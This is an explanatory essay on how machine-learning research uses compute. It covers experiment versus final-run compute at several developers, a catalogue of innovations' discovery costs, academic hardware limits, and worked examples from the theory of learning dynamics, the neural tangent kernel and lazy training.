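# Machine-learning research with and without large training runs, and how far AI labour can speed up each

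## What machine-learning research spends its compute on

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to data, instead of having a programmer write out every rule. Researchers in the field look for better ways to do the fitting and try to explain why current methods work. Some of this research takes a mathematician and a whiteboard, and some takes an hour on one chip. Other questions, such as whether a new design still helps in a model as large as the ones AI companies sell, may have no reliable answer until somebody trains a very large model. All of this research needs labour, which AI systems now supply alongside people, and most of it also needs compute, the arithmetic that computer chips do.

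### Models, training runs and FLOP

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are, and is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training consists of feeding the model data, working out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, making those changes, and repeating this many thousands of times. A training run is this whole process, from start to finish.

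Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, often follows. Post-training then turns the model into something people can use. It may include supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

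Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind chips perform. They count a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). For an ordinary language model a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Take Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose costs Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured stage by stage. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, and its pretraining covered 6 trillion tokens:

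6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run used Nvidia H100 chips, which have a top speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A single chip at that speed would need 37 years to finish the run. The run actually took 1.05 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), which is 120 years for one chip or about six weeks for a thousand. The chips therefore averaged a little under a third of their top speed. This is normal, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

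Commercial models are larger. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user relayed a statement by Anthropic that most of its recent models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. That figure is nearly ninety times the compute used for the Olmo run.

A developer can get a better model by buying more compute or by finding a better method. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, and the usual measure of it is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. With invented numbers:

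- Old method: 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss.
- New method: 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4.

A developer who adopts the new method and keeps the old budget trains as if it had four times the chips. "Method" here includes training data as well as algorithms, and the research institute Epoch AI thinks most of the measured progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, though a gain at that modest scale may not carry over to a large run.

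### The research cycle

Interviews in Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, suggest how people find such improvements. Eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities described their work, and their accounts fit a repeating loop of hypothesis, experiment and results. If we separate writing an experiment from running it, the loop has four steps, which need very different amounts of compute.

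| Step | What happens | Labour | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Read earlier work, pick a question, plan a test | Nearly everything | Almost none |
| Code | Write the change, prepare data, find bugs | Most of the researcher's hours | A little, for short test runs |
| Run | Train models with and without the change | Some watching | Nearly everything |
| Analysis | Test the models, compare them, decide what to do next | A good deal | Some, for the tests |

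Owen's interviewees considered planning vital but fairly quick. Coding and debugging took far longer, and were central even to the work of senior people who managed teams. One interviewee had spent at least a month writing variants of sparse attention, a technique in which a model compares each token with only some of the others.

Labour and compute also affect each other. Another interviewee imagined asking an AI agent to try out a published method and being told that it failed. If nobody can tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a coding mistake, researchers learn very little from the run, however much compute it used. Good labour makes each run more useful, and when runs need a lot of compute, it is worth thinking for longer before starting one.

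### Experiments and final runs

When people quote the cost of training a model, they usually mean the cost of the final run, which produces the released version. Experiment compute is the compute developers use for the trial runs and tests around that run, and it is far larger than the compute used for the final run itself.

The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, is that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up about 10% of its spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The total is based on press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors. These were $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that "multiple" meant two, and so counted $2 billion for research compute.

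The 10% is a rough estimate, because the investor figures included projections for the last quarter and OpenAI has never published the size of its runs. For GPT-4.5, an especially large model, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so final runs would be the main expense only if there were several errors in the same direction.

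The other 90% went to trial runs at various scales, basic research, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released to the public, so it is a little loose to say that it all went to experiments, as people often do.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The comparison was possible because both disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it into dollars, using a range of chip prices and of chip utilisation (the fraction of top speed that a run achieves). Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent more than twenty times as much as either.

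The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they cannot settle whether companies behind the frontier copy what works and skip much of the experimenting, as one might expect. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's higher figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and drops to about 12% without that product line.

These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because jobs crash and machines sit idle between jobs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys less computation, so experiments' share of FLOP is probably lower than their share of spending.

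For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues had the developers' own records of chip use, which provide a check that doesn't depend on financial estimates. Development took 82.2% of 8.34 million GPU-hours, compared with about half for an earlier generation of Olmo models. They attribute the increase to the added stages, each of which has its own settings and data choices to test.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
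|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

Pretraining has the lowest development share only because its final runs are so big. Its experiments still took about 41% of all development hours, more than any other item, and trials of data mixtures and mid-training took another 35%. The totals exclude 4.9 million hours spent generating synthetic data on a different kind of chip.

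In the post-training stages, development used between 10 and 34 times as much compute as the final runs. This agrees with a rule of thumb in a technical book published by Manning, that developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. The book's example is Tülu 3, a recipe that took thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models.

### What the experiments consist of

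The most detailed public account of the experiments themselves concerns Moshi, a model of 7 billion parameters that holds spoken conversations in real time. Its developer, the French laboratory Kyutai, opened its logs of 3,534 training runs to outside researchers. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, sorted the compute by purpose:

- 71% went to designing the model and tuning its settings, including ideas that Kyutai later dropped.
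- Almost 14% went to debugging and to failed runs.
- 11% went to safety analyses and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributed.
- Less than 4% went to training the final models.

The runs varied in size by a factor of a thousand or more. Those using less than one GPU-day each made up 42% of all runs but used very little of the compute. The largest 13%, about 460 runs, used 89% of the compute, and just nineteen runs of more than three GPU-years each used 30%. A team could therefore run several times as many small experiments without using much more compute, but a shortage of compute limits how many large ones it can run.

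Moshi may also show why some projects need so many large experiments. The system starts from a fairly conventional text model, and the final run took 15.5% of that component's compute, compared with 3.9% for the pretraining of the new speech model. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that text models benefit from years of accumulated knowledge, including scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as compute, data or parameters grow. These let a team test an idea on a small model and predict what will happen in a large one. Speech models had no comparable body of results, so Kyutai had to do more of its testing at full size. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one project, and Kyutai was also a new laboratory building everything from scratch, which would have increased the compute it spent on experiments anyway.

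Experiments use most of the compute, so the size of a model's final training run is a poor guide to the total compute used to develop it. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's research compute budget was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

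### Labour and compute as separate inputs

AI companies already spend more on research compute than on staff. In the 2025 accounts that Epoch AI compiled, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. The staff figures include employees who aren't researchers, so the gap between research compute and researchers' pay must be even wider.

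The supply of labour is now growing faster than the supply of compute. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use AI systems that write and run code, valuing that use at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's compute is growing much more slowly, at a rate that Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates as threefold a year. Usage can overstate labour, since an agent can generate a lot of text and achieve little, and monthly doubling cannot last long. Still, the cost of writing an experiment is falling much faster than the cost of running it.

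AI labour also needs compute, because the agents run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that runs their experiments as separate inputs, alongside human labour, and any of the three could become the bottleneck. Cheap AI labour replaces the main expense of research that consists mostly of thinking and coding, but a project that requires dozens of runs of several GPU-years each still needs chips for those runs. If research labour becomes abundant and compute does not, which directions of machine-learning research speed up, and by how much?

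## What it means for research to depend on large training runs

People call research "compute-heavy" for several different reasons. One project uses an enormous number of operations, while another needs hundreds of chips but only for an hour. A method may be cheap to find and still hard to trust until somebody has tried it in a large model, or it may be useless to anyone who isn't training one. These are separate properties, and a project can have one without the others. Four questions pull them apart:

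1. How many operations does discovery take? The answer is the total compute, in FLOP, of the experiments that led to the result, including the ones that failed.
2. How much hardware must be available at once? The answer is a speed, in FLOP/s, although memory and the connections between chips matter too.
3. How large a run is needed to confirm the result? The answer is the smallest run that would persuade a developer to risk a frontier-scale run on the method.
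4. At what scale does the result pay off? The answer is the size of model or run at which the method starts to save a worthwhile amount of compute, or makes something newly possible.

Discovery and confirmation both use experiment compute. The hardware requirement mostly determines who can do the work. The payoff scale requires no additional research compute, because a developer who trains large models was going to train them anyway.

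The optimiser Muon, for example, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. An optimiser is the rule that turns calculated adjustments into changes to a model's parameters. According to the blogger varunneal, refinements to Muon helped cut the speedrun record from 45 minutes to about 2.2. Some tests were even smaller. *Muon opimizer*, the PyPI listing for Muon's code, mentions an image-classification record that fell from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip.

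None of this showed that Muon would work in a large language model. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the run that confirmed it, which trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that run took about 10²³ FLOP, over a hundred million times the compute of the 2.6-second run. To scale Muon up, the team also had to add a term that keeps parameters small and adjust the size of the updates. At larger scale, Muon proved twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the long-standing default, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that the frontier-scale DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate version of it. Muon therefore took very little compute to find but a large training run to confirm, and it saves the most compute in the largest runs.

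### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Muon could be an outlier. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers a broader sample of 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 (from Meta) and DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese developer DeepSeek). For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Where that paper described its hardware, Barnett also recorded the hardware's combined top speed in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second).

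Nine of the 36 innovations, or 25%, used negligible FLOP. Among the rest, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Chip performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

| Kind of innovation | Number | With negligible FLOP | Range of the rest (FLOP) |
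|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 0 | 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Training process | 6 | 0 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Data and tokenisation | 4 | 1 | 9 × 10¹⁸ to 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Cheaper training steps | 7 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | 6 | 1 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²² |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | 6.6 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ |

Within most kinds of paper, compute varies by a factor of several thousand or more, so you can't infer much about a paper's compute from a topic such as architecture. Scaling laws are an exception, as both entries used a lot of compute. This is to be expected, since fitting a scaling law means training models at many scales.

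Barnett examined whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute, looking at how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. Limiting total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half, as would limiting hardware to the capacity of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

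The half that fits under the cap consists mostly of older innovations. If we take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP as a round figure for GPT-2, 17 of the 22 innovations published before 2023 fit, but only 4 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024 do. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible FLOP would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be about a thousand H100s.

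The hardware result also depends on incomplete data. Only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, and nine of the 13 without one used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s running at top speed would need about three months for the smallest of those nine and a year and a half for the largest, so a hardware cap would have allowed this work but made it very slow.

It is also unclear how much of the growth was necessary. Barnett measured the compute that researchers used, and researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments. They would presumably have tested ideas in smaller models and dropped the bad ones sooner if their compute had been tightly capped. The estimates therefore don't measure the minimum compute needed to find each method.

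### Two hard cases: the Transformer and ZeRO

The original experiments on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, used little compute by today's standards. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports training its models on a single machine with eight P100 chips, which took 12 hours for the base version and three and a half days for the big one. The machine's combined top speed was about 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of a single H100's. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at top speed could do in about eleven hours.

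This was enough to confirm the machine-translation result the team was after. On a standard English-to-French test, the big Transformer scored 41.8. The best earlier system, a combination of several models that had used about fifty times as much training compute, scored 41.29. On English to German, the big Transformer scored more than two points higher than the best earlier system.

But two translation tests could not establish that the same design would suit a general language model trained on trillions of tokens. Establishing that took years of larger runs by other teams, which are not counted in the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used for the original experiments. The Transformer improved results immediately at small scale, and its advantage grows as runs get larger. The final pretraining run of Olmo 3, which uses a descendant of this architecture, took nearly 30,000 times the compute of the original experiments.

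ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) is almost the opposite case. It addresses a memory problem in ordinary data parallelism, where every chip keeps a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The copy includes the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's state, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model of 1.5 billion parameters therefore fills 24 gigabytes before the chip stores any intermediate results. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, found that on chips with 32 gigabytes this approach ran out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters.

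*ZeRO: Memory Optimizations Toward Training Trillion Parameter Models* proposes splitting a model's training state across chips, so that each chip holds only a part and fetches the other parts when it needs them. In the paper's example, this reduces the memory needed to train a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips from 120 gigabytes per chip to 1.9. The method requires up to 50% more communication between chips.

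Barnett lists ZeRO's discovery compute as negligible and its hardware as 50,000 TFLOP/s, nearly 600 times that of the machine used for the Transformer. Rajbhandari and colleagues needed 400 V100 chips because the effects they were measuring only appear on many chips. Between 64 and 400 chips, for instance, doubling the number of chips more than doubled the speed, since each chip had more memory free and could process larger batches. They did not need to train a model to the end for each test, because ZeRO does not change the outcome of training and they only had to measure speed and memory use.

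The compute used to test ZeRO was "negligible" only in relative terms. At the 15,000 TFLOP/s that the 400 chips achieved, one hour of testing comes to 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than all the experiments in the Transformer paper used. ZeRO avoided a long training run, but it needed many chips at once, so somebody with one chip and ten years could not have done the research despite having enough FLOP. Splitting the copy also matters only once a model no longer fits comfortably on one chip.

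A laboratory with thousands of chips can use 400 of them for an afternoon, so its ability to do work like ZeRO's depends mainly on having someone to write the code. The same project may be impossible for a small group. Both can make the initial discovery in research that follows the Transformer's pattern, but confirming it has to wait for someone with a large budget.

### Failed experiments, later checks and closed laboratories

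Barnett counts only the experiments reported in each paper, so the totals leave out failures and early exploration. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, by Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), reports a survey of first authors that gives some idea of the gap. In 140 cases, the researchers could compare the number of chips stated in the paper with the author's own figure. Authors reported using more chips than the paper stated in 46.4% of these cases, and fewer in 15%. Some said they had used the extra chips for experiments they later left out. Because the survey compared chips rather than operations, we can't use it to calculate how much to raise Barnett's figures.

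If every innovation had taken ten times its published compute, 15 of the 36 would still fit under 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 21 on the published figures. The finding that many useful methods took little compute to discover would still hold with a fairly large error of this kind, though "about half" would become "about two in five".

Later validation is a more serious omission, as the case of Muon suggests. The catalogue does include two cases in which DeepSeek tested a method introduced by others. One was fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. The original experiments used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's check used 8.6 × 10²². The other was multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. The original experiments used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek used 1.7 × 10²³ to test its own version. In both cases, validation took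 as much compute as the original experiments to within a factor of about two, but those experiments were already large. When a method is first tested in a tiny model, validating it later can take vastly more compute than the original work.

DeepSeek's habit of citing its own work may also exaggerate the growth rate. Five of the 17 innovations Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. All five date from 2024, and four used around 10²³ FLOP.

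The closed laboratories are missing, as is all research on post-training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute, partly because the work needed large experiments. This is a fair reason for caution in generalising from published papers. However, the essay also lists the Transformer-based language model, and a very rich company developed the Transformer itself on only eight chips. Companies with the most compute also tend to hire the best-paid researchers, so their record doesn't show that the innovations came from having more compute.

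### Compute use across research areas

Barnett's 36 innovations are all ones that succeeded. Most machine-learning papers never influence a frontier model, and they use modest hardware. Hao and colleagues identified 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) among those accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among the papers that reported the number of chips used, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more.

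Only pretraining papers stood out, reporting significantly more chips than papers on post-training or on inference, meaning the use of finished models. The differences between fields such as language, vision and security were not statistically significant. Pretraining accounted for 13.3% of the papers, post-training for 36.1% and inference for 48.7%. This fits the idea that reliance on large amounts of hardware is concentrated in one part of machine learning, but only about one paper in six stated how many chips it used, so the results could be heavily biased.

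In a larger set of papers on natural language processing, reported computing capacity does differ by topic. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 5,360 named both the type and the number of chips. Papers on AI agents, models for code and language modelling reported the most capacity, and papers on syntax, sentiment and discourse the least. Median capacity rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, roughly that of four A100s. Over the whole period, 95% of the papers were at or below 6,048 TFLOP/s, so nearly all would have fitted under Barnett's cap of eight H100s.

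These figures cover only hardware. Eight chips may have run for an hour or for three months, and a paper that relies on a commercial model accessed over the internet may report no chips. Academic influence also does not follow compute closely. Chen and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

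### A small experiment in a laboratory and in a university

Whether an experiment counts as small depends on who is running it. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The researchers could typically use one to eight chips for days at a time, or for weeks if they were better equipped. Most (85%) had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. Some 41% had no way to combine several machines on their institution's cluster, which would rule out a project like ZeRO however long they were willing to wait.

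Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what such hardware can do. Training Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 chips. With ordinary settings, retraining it on four A100s would take 41 days. Searching through combinations of memory-saving and speed-up techniques cut this to 18 days. Better engineering therefore made this experiment feasible without new chips. The version with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days on the same four chips.

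Some of the published experiments in Barnett's catalogue are much larger relative to a university group's compute than to a laboratory's. The comparison below assumes that a university group has four A100s running at top speed, which no real run sustains, and that a laboratory trains models with 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit Anthropic gave for most of its recent models. Two of the methods concern mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters.

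| Experiments behind | FLOP | Time on four A100s | Share of a 10²⁶ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours | 0.00004% |
| A way to spread tokens evenly among experts | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 26 days | 0.003% |
| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3 years | 0.1% |
| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 years | 0.4% |

A laboratory could run 250 projects the size of the multi-token prediction study with the compute of one such model, while a university group would need a decade to run one of those projects. Researchers' access to compute was already very unequal before the recent growth in spending. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of respondents had access to fewer than eight chips, while 6.6% had access to 85.6% of all the chips counted.

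Conferences have to decide how to judge small-scale results when the researchers lack the compute to confirm them at larger scale. The Conference on Language Modeling, whose guidelines Hao and colleagues reproduce, tells reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale compute and that some small-scale results will fail at larger scale. Others will hold up, and the conference asks its committee to "make a bet on them".

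## Mathematical theory of how networks learn

Mathematical theory depends less on large training runs than any other direction in machine learning. A theorem about a simple network needs no training run, and one chip is usually enough to check whether the theorem's approximations hold in a real network. Conference reviewers usually have to guess whether results from small experiments will hold in large models, but theorists can often avoid this.

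Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which pass data through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, called weights, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. Each number the layer produces is the output of one neuron. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers. The basic method for lowering the loss is gradient descent, in which a setting called the learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step.

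Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, collect the field's main results and argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging from them. It would resemble the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without following each molecule. They are arguing for their own field, and some of them produced the results they describe, but their starting point is hard to dispute. Researchers know the exact rule by which every weight changes, and they can record every weight at every step, which is rare in science. The theory is hard because so many weights interact.

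### A two-layer network with an exact solution

The simplest useful model is a linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product, so a single layer can represent anything a deep linear network can. But as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out, adding a hidden layer dramatically changes the course of learning.

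Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of learning exactly. They split a task into components, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. In data about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one roses from daisies. Their solution assumes that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equal in variance, and that the starting weights are aligned, so that each component has its own weights and does not affect the others.

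Let p be a component's weight in the first layer and q its weight in the second. The network has then learned the component to strength a = pq, and training should bring a up to s. For very small steps, gradient descent gives:

dp/dt = q(s − a) and dq/dt = p(s − a)

Each weight grows in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight. By the product rule, da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start equal they stay equal, so p² + q² = 2a and:

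da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Separating the variables and integrating from a starting value a₀ gives the time needed to reach any a:

t = (1/2s) × ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which the component is half learned, (1/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001:

- Strength 4: ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04
- Strength 1: ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The inverse formula, a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀), gives the whole course of learning:

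| Time | Share of the strength-4 component learned | Share of the strength-1 component learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 1.04 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 2.00 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 3.45 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 5.00 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The network learns the strong component almost completely before it makes visible progress on the weak one. The loss, defined here as half the sum of the squared errors, therefore falls in stages. It drops from 8.5 to 0.49 by t = 1.5, reaches only 0.41 by t = 2.35, and then falls faster as the network learns the weak component. Someone watching only the loss might conclude during the plateau that training had finished and stop the run.

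The order comes from the second layer. In a one-layer network, each component follows da/dt = s − a, so every component that starts near zero is half learned at t ≈ 0.69, regardless of its strength s.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on a dataset of 32 items arranged in a family tree, each with 1,000 features. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. A network with a nonlinear function in its hidden layer followed them more roughly, though Saxe and colleagues thought this match probably depended on the task. They also predicted that the number of training steps needed would level off as networks got deeper, and confirmed this with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A single modern chip can train any of these networks. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that the same mathematics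 reproduces some features of how young children learn concepts, such as the progression from broad categories to narrow ones.

Real data usually break the first assumption. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar brightness, so the inputs are correlated, and the speed of learning depends on the inputs' variance as well as on s. Random starting weights break the second assumption. Components then compete for the same neurons at first, which delays learning, though the formula stays a good approximation if the weights start small. Nonlinear functions limit the solution more seriously. Many are nearly linear for small values, so the solution may describe early training well, but Saxe and colleagues did not expect it to remain accurate once the weights had grown.

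### Linearised networks and the neural tangent kernel

The order in which components are learned depends on the starting weights. If each component of the same network starts at p = 10 and q = 0, the output still begins at zero. Gradient descent keeps p² − q² constant, so by the time the strong component reaches a = 4, q has risen to 0.4 and p has moved only from 10 to 10.008. The factor p² + q² stays within half a percent of 100, so da/dt ≈ 100(s − a). Both components are now half learned at t ≈ 0.007, so the strong one is no longer learned first.

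That factor is a small example of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network f and two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Each gradient lists how much the output changes when each weight moves slightly. The kernel therefore measures how far a training step on x′ shifts the network's output on x. For f(x) = pqx, the kernel is (p² + q²)xx′. In the first example, p² + q² grew from 0.002 to 8 as the network learned the strong component, but in the second it barely changed.

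When the kernel is constant, a linearised network can replace the real one. It takes the starting network and adds a straight-line correction for each weight's movement:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. The linearised network is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of the data. Training it is a convex problem, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the basic idea of NTK theory as replacing a highly non-convex problem with a convex one when the network is wide enough.

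Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the swap becomes exact for networks in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, as the layers' widths grow to infinity one after another. At any finite width the kernel is random at the start of training, but as the widths grow it approaches a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights. In this limit the kernel also stays fixed throughout training, so a theorist can calculate it without training anything.

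With a squared-error loss, the error again splits into components, and component i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where λᵢ depends on the kernel and the data. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest values of λᵢ were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first component's error therefore halves about every 15 units of time, and the next two halve about every 640 and 890 units. A wide network in this limit learns some patterns quickly but may need an impractically long run to learn others.

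Their experiments compared real networks with the infinite-width limit. At width 500 the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps, and at width 10,000 it hardly moved. The wider network had about 200 million weights, which fit easily on one chip. In another test, networks only 50 neurons wide, trained on four data points, gave a spread of answers close to the predicted one. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinear function, but the experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a corner at zero. The result therefore probably holds more widely than the theorem.

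Simon and colleagues write that the linearised theory shows how a network's architecture favours some functions over others, and that it accurately predicts the test error of linearised networks. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which moves the weights relatively little, is close to linear. However, in the infinite limit the patterns of activity inside the network do not change during training, so NTK theory does not explain how real networks build new internal features from their data.

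### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the scale of a model's output is a more general cause of linear behaviour than extreme width. If the output of almost any model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the data, and over such a short distance the model is nearly linear in its weights. The paper proves that over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α, and that the real and linearised outputs differ by a similar amount. It calls this lazy training. In the opposite case, which researchers call the rich or feature-learning regime, the weights must move far and the internal features change with them.

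Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to find out which regime explains the success of practical networks. For the linearised versions, they set α to ten million.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
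| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Two older methods that use fixed features and a linear classifier had scored 82.3% and 84.2% on the same test, so the linearised networks did worse than techniques that learn no features. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the linearised networks also failed to fit their training data, the linearised problem being hard to solve numerically. Another group's specially designed linearised network had reached 77.4%, which is still well short of 90%. A few experiments at this modest scale were enough to show that a mathematically successful theory had left out something important.

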